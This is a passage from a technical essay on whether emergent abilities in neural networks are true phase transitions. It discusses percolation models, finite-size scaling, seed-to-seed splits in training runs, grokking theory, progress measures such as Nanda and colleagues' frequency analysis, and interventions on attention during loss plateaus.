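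The predicted exponent also assumes that the network learns a pair after seeing it once, which conflicts with the timing. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so the network sees some 32 pairs per iteration and would reach 4,025 different pairs after about 130 iterations, whereas the real onset comes at 10,000. In another calculation, Lubana and colleagues assume that the network must see a pair at least four times to learn it. Counting only such pairs moves the predicted onset to about 7,000 iterations, much closer to the real one. But the onset would then grow roughly as $|K|^{0.85}$, because each pair comes up less often when there are more properties. Under these assumptions, the percolation model can match the exponent or the timing, but not both.

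The experiment doesn't show narrowing either. Dividing the horizontal axis by a power of |K| lines up the onsets, just as dividing model size by a power of L lined up the exact-match curves. The theory predicts that the bend at the threshold sharpens as the graph grows, but not that the whole rise narrows. Percolation here is a continuous transition, in which the largest cluster grows from zero in proportion to p − p_c just above the threshold. In a simple infinite random graph, that cluster contains 10% of the points at an average of 1.05 lines per point, 50% at 1.39 and 90% at 2.56, so the rise still has a relative width of 1.1.

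A continuous transition can therefore be real and still fail the test. The 2024 preprint's definition of emergence required a "nonlinear" improvement. Lubana and colleagues changed this to "discontinuous" in the 2025 conference version, but that term doesn't strictly fit their own percolation model.

### Why language models lack a clean size variable

Finite-size scaling needs a control variable and a separate measure of system size. Most published emergence curves use parameter count as the control variable and have no separate measure of size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that the jumps reported for language models differ from physical phase transitions in many ways.

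One could instead plot scores against training data and compare models with different numbers of parameters. But depth, width, learning rate and sometimes the training text usually change with the parameter count. The task also stays the same as language models grow, unlike in the binary perceptron and the attention layer, so a shift or a steeper slope may reflect only spare capacity.

The three networks of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters described earlier come close to such a comparison. Their exam scores fell on one curve when plotted against pre-training loss. If parameter count were a system size in the physicist's sense and the threshold were a first-order jump, the larger networks' curves should have been visibly steeper.

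Published model families also come in few sizes, and researchers usually have only one training run per size, so they can't separate the width of the transition from the variation between runs. With so few data points, fitting both s_c and ν can make many different curves appear to collapse.

Researchers can still vary the size of the task. They could give one family of models sums of five, ten and twenty digits and check whether exact match rises over the same factor in model size each time. If the rise narrowed as the sums got longer, that would contradict the power-law version of the metric account, but it wouldn't show that anything jumps.

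## Two competing solutions, or one hidden quantity rising smoothly?

The third proposed signature concerns behavior near the threshold. In a first-order transition, two distinct solutions coexist there, so networks that differ only in their random start should split into two groups, with few in between. In the rival account, a hidden quantity rises smoothly and a steep function turns it into a score, so a measurement of that quantity (a progress measure) should rise throughout the plateau while the visible score stays flat. Researchers have found both patterns, but each can also arise under the other account.

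### One design, trained two hundred times

Most published emergence curves show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size and changed only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. (This is not the group behind *Shattered Compositionality*.)

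In their main task, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds per network size, exact-match accuracy at many sizes split into a low group and a high group. The share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually as the networks grew, except in the step from two layers to three. However, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, as it would if the share of successful runs rose only from 45% to 55%.

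In a second task, networks had to count from one number to another, in test sequences twice as long as any in training. Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds and plotted a separate curve for each. With seed 93, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly as the networks grew, while with seed 205 it improved almost in a straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws. Over some range of widths, average accuracy fell as the networks got wider because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving.

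Success still required a minimum size. Networks with one layer never managed the longer counts, however wide they were, even though they counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. The high group appeared abruptly at three layers or two attention heads, at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded. The paper concludes that "the discontinuities are real" in each run, while the probability of success changes smoothly with size.

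Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on a mix of news text and MMLU exam questions, with 80 random restarts per mix. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near 0%. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% while another reached 25% or more. With more than 20% exam questions, all the runs scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. Scores near 0% are far below guessing because those models didn't produce a valid option. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a run learned the answer format, and is little evidence of how well it knew the subjects.

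The third experiment comes closest to a case of two competing solutions. Small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "The dog that can't swim can run" into "Can the dog that can't swim run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb instead and gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. On test sentences that distinguish them, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster averaging around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%, which means they consistently applied the simpler rule.

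### Two peaks from one

If accuracy rises steeply with the underlying skill, runs can cluster at both ends of the accuracy scale even when the distribution of skill has a single peak. Two peaks in accuracy therefore don't by themselves show that there are two kinds of network.

Suppose many runs of one network produce 20-token answers. The median loss per token is 0.035, so the median exact match is 50%. The logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of the runs have a token accuracy between 77% and 99.5%. Exact match is below 10% in 27% of runs and above 90% in 17%, but each ten-point band between 10% and 70% contains only 5% to 7% of runs, so a histogram of exact match would show two peaks.

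The table compares these runs with a population that really has two groups. In that population, half the runs have losses around 0.5 and half around 0.002, and the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group.

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match below 10% | 27% | 50% |
| Exact match 10% to 90% | 55% | 1% |
| Exact match above 90% | 17% | 49% |
| Loss per token above 0.1 | 30% | 50% |
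| Loss per token 0.01 to 0.1 | 43% | under 0.1% |
| Loss per token below 0.01 | 27% | 50% |

The distribution of losses peaks in the middle for the first population and has a gap there for the second. The split therefore counts as evidence of two solutions only if it appears in a measure like the loss.

Zhao and colleagues checked this by taking the highest loss on any single token in each test sum and averaging over the sums. The two groups remained, as they did in the log-probability of the right answers on MMLU and on question formation, where Hartigan's dip test rejected a single peak. But the loss on ordinary training text had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so the split doesn't simply reflect noise in training as a whole.

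The paper argues that these measures can't create groups by thresholding because they are continuous. Continuity does rule out a cutoff, but a steep continuous curve can also create groups. In the example above, exact match is a continuous function of the loss, exp(−20 × loss), and it still turns one peak into two.

The highest token loss is still a better measure than exact match because it keeps the bad runs apart. On 20 tokens, token losses of 1 and 2 both give an exact match of practically zero. But the loss can also bunch runs together if the network has to combine several subskills internally. In the earlier example with ten subskills and 100 possible answers, subskill accuracies of 0.3 and 0.5 give losses of 4.60 and 4.51, while accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99 give losses of 0.20 and 0.10. A broad, single-peaked spread of subskill accuracy could therefore produce two peaks in the loss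 as well. The results rule out exact match as the only cause of the split, but a steep function inside the network could still be causing it.

An empty gap is stronger evidence of two competing solutions than two peaks are. If no run has a loss between 0.01 and 0.1, no run can have an exact match between 14% and 82%. An increasing, continuous rescaling can make the gap look wider or narrower, but can't close it.

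### Runs that are merely late

Even a real gap can appear without two competing solutions. Suppose every run eventually learns the task, after a plateau of anywhere from 5,000 to 50,000 steps, and the loss then falls over 500 steps. If all training stops at step 20,000, a third of the runs have learned the task, two thirds haven't, and only about 1% are in between. The failed runs were on the same path as the others and needed more time.

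Something similar happens in language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The models' developers had saved copies every 1,000 training steps. In one test, the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and checked whether its most likely next token was "9". Runs of the same size learned this at very different times, and some small models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

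The probability of the right token also rose abruptly, from very small to large between two neighbouring saved copies of the model. That probability is a continuous measure, but the copies are 1,000 steps apart, so the rise could still have been gradual on a finer scale. Each test used a single prompt because timing varies slightly between prompts. A benchmark that averages over many prompts would blur the rise, though the paper's appendix reports similar findings with several prompts.

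Dependence on the starting weights doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on the sparse parity problem described earlier. Learning times varied widely across different starting weights, but were similar when they repeated training from the same starting weights with different examples. The starting weights therefore influenced when a network learned the rule, whereas in a first-order transition they can determine which solution the network reaches.

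Longer training separates the two cases better. Late runs eventually join the successful group, while runs at a second minimum stay there, or at least take a time to leave that grows very quickly with system size. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition and counting networks until they had converged on the training lengths. This makes lateness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because performance on longer problems can keep changing after the training loss has settled.

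### Grokking as a transition among neurons

Grokking, or delayed success on new examples, is the clearest case of late learning. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derived a first-order transition for two tasks on which networks grok.

They considered networks trained with noise until their statistics stop changing, and varied the amount of data, the noise or the number of neurons. Training time doesn't appear in the theory. In the first task, the teacher is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a smaller cubic term. The order parameter Φ belongs to a single hidden neuron and measures its overlap with the teacher's weights. For large input dimension d, the probability of each overlap has the form

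$$p(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)},$$

where S doesn't grow with d. Below the threshold, S has its lowest point at Φ = 0, so neurons fluctuate around zero overlap. At the threshold, two more points near Φ = +1 and Φ = −1 become equally low. The threshold depends on a single combination of the settings,

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise and σ_a² a measure of how large the output weights can be. For the teacher they used, the critical value is about 30.2. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons, the formula puts the transition at a noise level of 0.18. Rubin and colleagues found it around there in ensembles of 200 trained networks, and it sharpened as they scaled the networks up.

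Neurons switch a few at a time because each one that lines up with the teacher reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others. So the system stays balanced for a while, with some neurons near zero overlap with the teacher and others near full overlap. The paper compares this to water vapour under compression, which also forms droplets a few at a time. A histogram of the neurons' overlaps has separate peaks, but the output of the whole network changes continuously, with a kink where the two groups first coexist.

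The second task is modular addition, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock. In the calculated example, the mixture lasts while the noise falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the typical error shrinks by 30% over that range. So a first-order transition at the level of single neurons doesn't make the error jump here, unlike in the binary perceptron, where the error and the order parameter jump together.

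The formula for p(Φ) also suggests a stricter test than counting peaks. In a true first-order transition, overlap values between the two peaks become exponentially less likely as the system grows. If, with 100 inputs, the least likely of these values is 1/150 as likely as the peaks, then with 400 inputs it should be about one 500-millionth as likely. The seed experiments show splits at several network sizes, but they don't provide this test, because a wider or deeper network learning the same task isn't a larger copy of the same system.

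The theory leaves out much of what people mean by grokking. To make the equations solvable, it replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the network goes through the same internal changes with finite training sets, where the two errors differ. They don't derive the long delay during training.

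### What moves during the plateau

Three sets of experiments looked for a quantity that rises before the visible score.

Barak and colleagues argue that in the parity experiments, the gradient favours the right bits from the first step, even though training looks like a blind search that eventually gets lucky. They tested for blind search by training a million copies and recording when each one solved the problem. A blind search would succeed most often right at the start, but no copy finished early.

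In a small example, the bits are +1 or −1, so parity is a product, and the answer is the product of two bits out of five. A single neuron has five weights of 1 and outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. This neuron can't compute the answer, but if training rewards agreement between its output and the answer, the average gradient step raises the two relevant weights by 3/16 and lowers the three irrelevant ones by 1/16 (times the learning rate). With more bits, the difference between these changes shrinks, and more examples are needed to detect it. For k relevant bits out of n, the number needed is roughly proportional to $n^{k-1}$.

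The paper also proves that the plateau can take up nearly all of training. Consider a simplified network that multiplies three weighted sums, each over its own group of 10,000 bits, with one relevant bit per group. All weights start at 1. In suitable units of time, the relevant weights follow

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1-t},$$

while the others stay at 1. By t = 0.97 the relevant weights have grown about 33-fold, but the error has only fallen from 50% to 49%. It reaches zero before t = 1. Anyone who watched the relevant weights would see them double by t = 0.5. In the trained networks, the researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start, and it grew gradually while the loss and accuracy stayed flat.

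Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a much longer lead. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, and worked out the trained network's method. It represents each number as five angles, each of which turns at a different speed, or frequency, as the number increases. It then adds the two numbers' angles at each frequency and reads off the answer.

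They then went back through training with two new measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it shows how well the angle method works on its own. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training examples, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the angle method instead of memorisation.

In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after pass 9,400, as weight decay (a constant pull of all weights towards zero) removed the memorised solution. The excluded and restricted losses therefore started to change about 8,000 passes before the test loss did.

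In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained networks on new examples at every step, so the plateaus they studied did not involve memorisation. One task was to add each number in a list to the one before it, modulo 17, so that 3, 5, 16 becomes 3, 8, 4. A one-layer transformer quickly learned to copy the first number, but the loss then stayed high. During this plateau, the model often repeated the same output token, and its internal representations of different positions were almost parallel.

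The task determines which input positions matter for each output, so the researchers could measure the share of attention on the right positions. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. The increase came before the drop in loss by a much shorter interval than in modular addition, but the researchers could define the measure without first analyzing the inner workings of a trained network. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) had earlier reported a similar plateau in a transformer learning to fill in missing entries of a matrix. The transformer copied its input at first, and began to predict the missing entries when the loss dropped.

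### Does a smooth precursor make the jump an illusion?

Nanda and colleagues write that grokking, "rather than being a sudden shift", is a gradual process. On this view, the network improves throughout training, and the loss reflects the improvement only later. The opposing view is that the loss on new examples matters most to anyone who uses the network, so if that loss falls within a short stretch of training, the sudden fall is real whatever came before it.

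Both descriptions fit the same experiments, and the disagreement is partly about which quantity to call the "ability". A smooth precursor doesn't show that there was no transition. Each training step moves the weights only a little, so every network has quantities that change gradually before the loss falls, including the distance its weights have travelled. A precursor is informative only if it predicts something that the loss doesn't. The five frequencies in modular addition explain the change, but the researchers identified them in the finished network and say they can't predict when the change will come.

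A precursor in training time is also compatible with a true jump in the amount of data. Let R be the strength of the right solution and α the amount of data, and suppose that training follows the invented equation

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = (\alpha-1)\,R\,(1-R).$$

During training, R shrinks to 0 if α is below 1 and grows to 1 if α is above 1. The end result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at α = 1, although R changes smoothly in every training run. When α = 1.1 and R starts at 0.001, R takes 69 units of time to reach one half. Its log-odds rise at a constant rate of 0.1 per unit of time from the start, so they are a perfect progress measure, but we would learn nothing from finding them about the jump in the end result at α = 1.

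The example also shows that stopping training early can hide a jump. At α = 1.01, reaching one half takes ten times as long. If all runs stop at t = 200, the final strength climbs steeply but continuously, from 10% at α = 1.024 to 90% at α = 1.046. Longer training makes the climb steeper. The two accounts of modular addition can be reconciled in the same way, because Nanda and colleagues followed single runs through time, while Rubin and colleagues compared end states at different settings. Even within a single run, two solutions compete, since the memorised answers and the angle method coexist in the network for thousands of passes.

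A smooth precursor could also be the sum of many small, abrupt changes, like the smooth average losses discussed earlier. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found such changes in arithmetic and English text. They split changes in the loss by direction in weight space, then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. Each drop in the total loss came from the network learning one output bit, and the order in which it learned them varied between seeds.

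### What interventions add

Many quantities change during a plateau, and most may be unrelated to the ability. The number of training steps, for example, also rises smoothly. Intervening on a precursor can show whether it is part of the mechanism.

Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the finished network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they blocked all ten internal directions that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. This shows that the finished network depends on the angle method, but not that the method's slow growth determined when the test loss fell.

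Gopalani and Hu intervened during training, which gives more direct evidence about timing. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. The plateau disappeared when they gave new networks the final attention weights of a trained one and let the other layers learn from scratch. It remained when they gave the networks the final weights of the later layers instead. Learning where to attend was therefore the slow step in this task.

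Baherwani and colleagues did something similar in Pythia, though only after training. They took the last saved copy that failed a test and the first one that passed it, and inserted attention patterns from the later copy into the earlier one. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the later copy's performance. They had chosen the heads for their effect on the same prompt, which made a good result more likely. Even so, the rest of the earlier copy must already have been able to use those patterns.

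None of these interventions shows whether the plateau is a separate solution or a slow stretch on the way to the only one. A small push during training would better distinguish the two. In Nam and colleagues' skill model, raising the skill strength on the plateau from 0.001 to 0.01 shortens the remaining wait by about a third, because growth continues from the new value. If the plateau were a metastable state, training would undo a small push, and only a push large enough to cross the barrier would have a lasting effect.

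The reverse test checks for the hysteresis described earlier by taking a network that has solved the task and training it further with less data. Cui and colleagues' attention layer passes a related test, because gradient descent ends at either minimum depending on where it starts. In the invented equation for R, the good solution decays as soon as α falls below 1, even though the end result jumps at α = 1. A jump therefore doesn't require a second stable solution, and failing the reverse test wouldn't rule out a jump.
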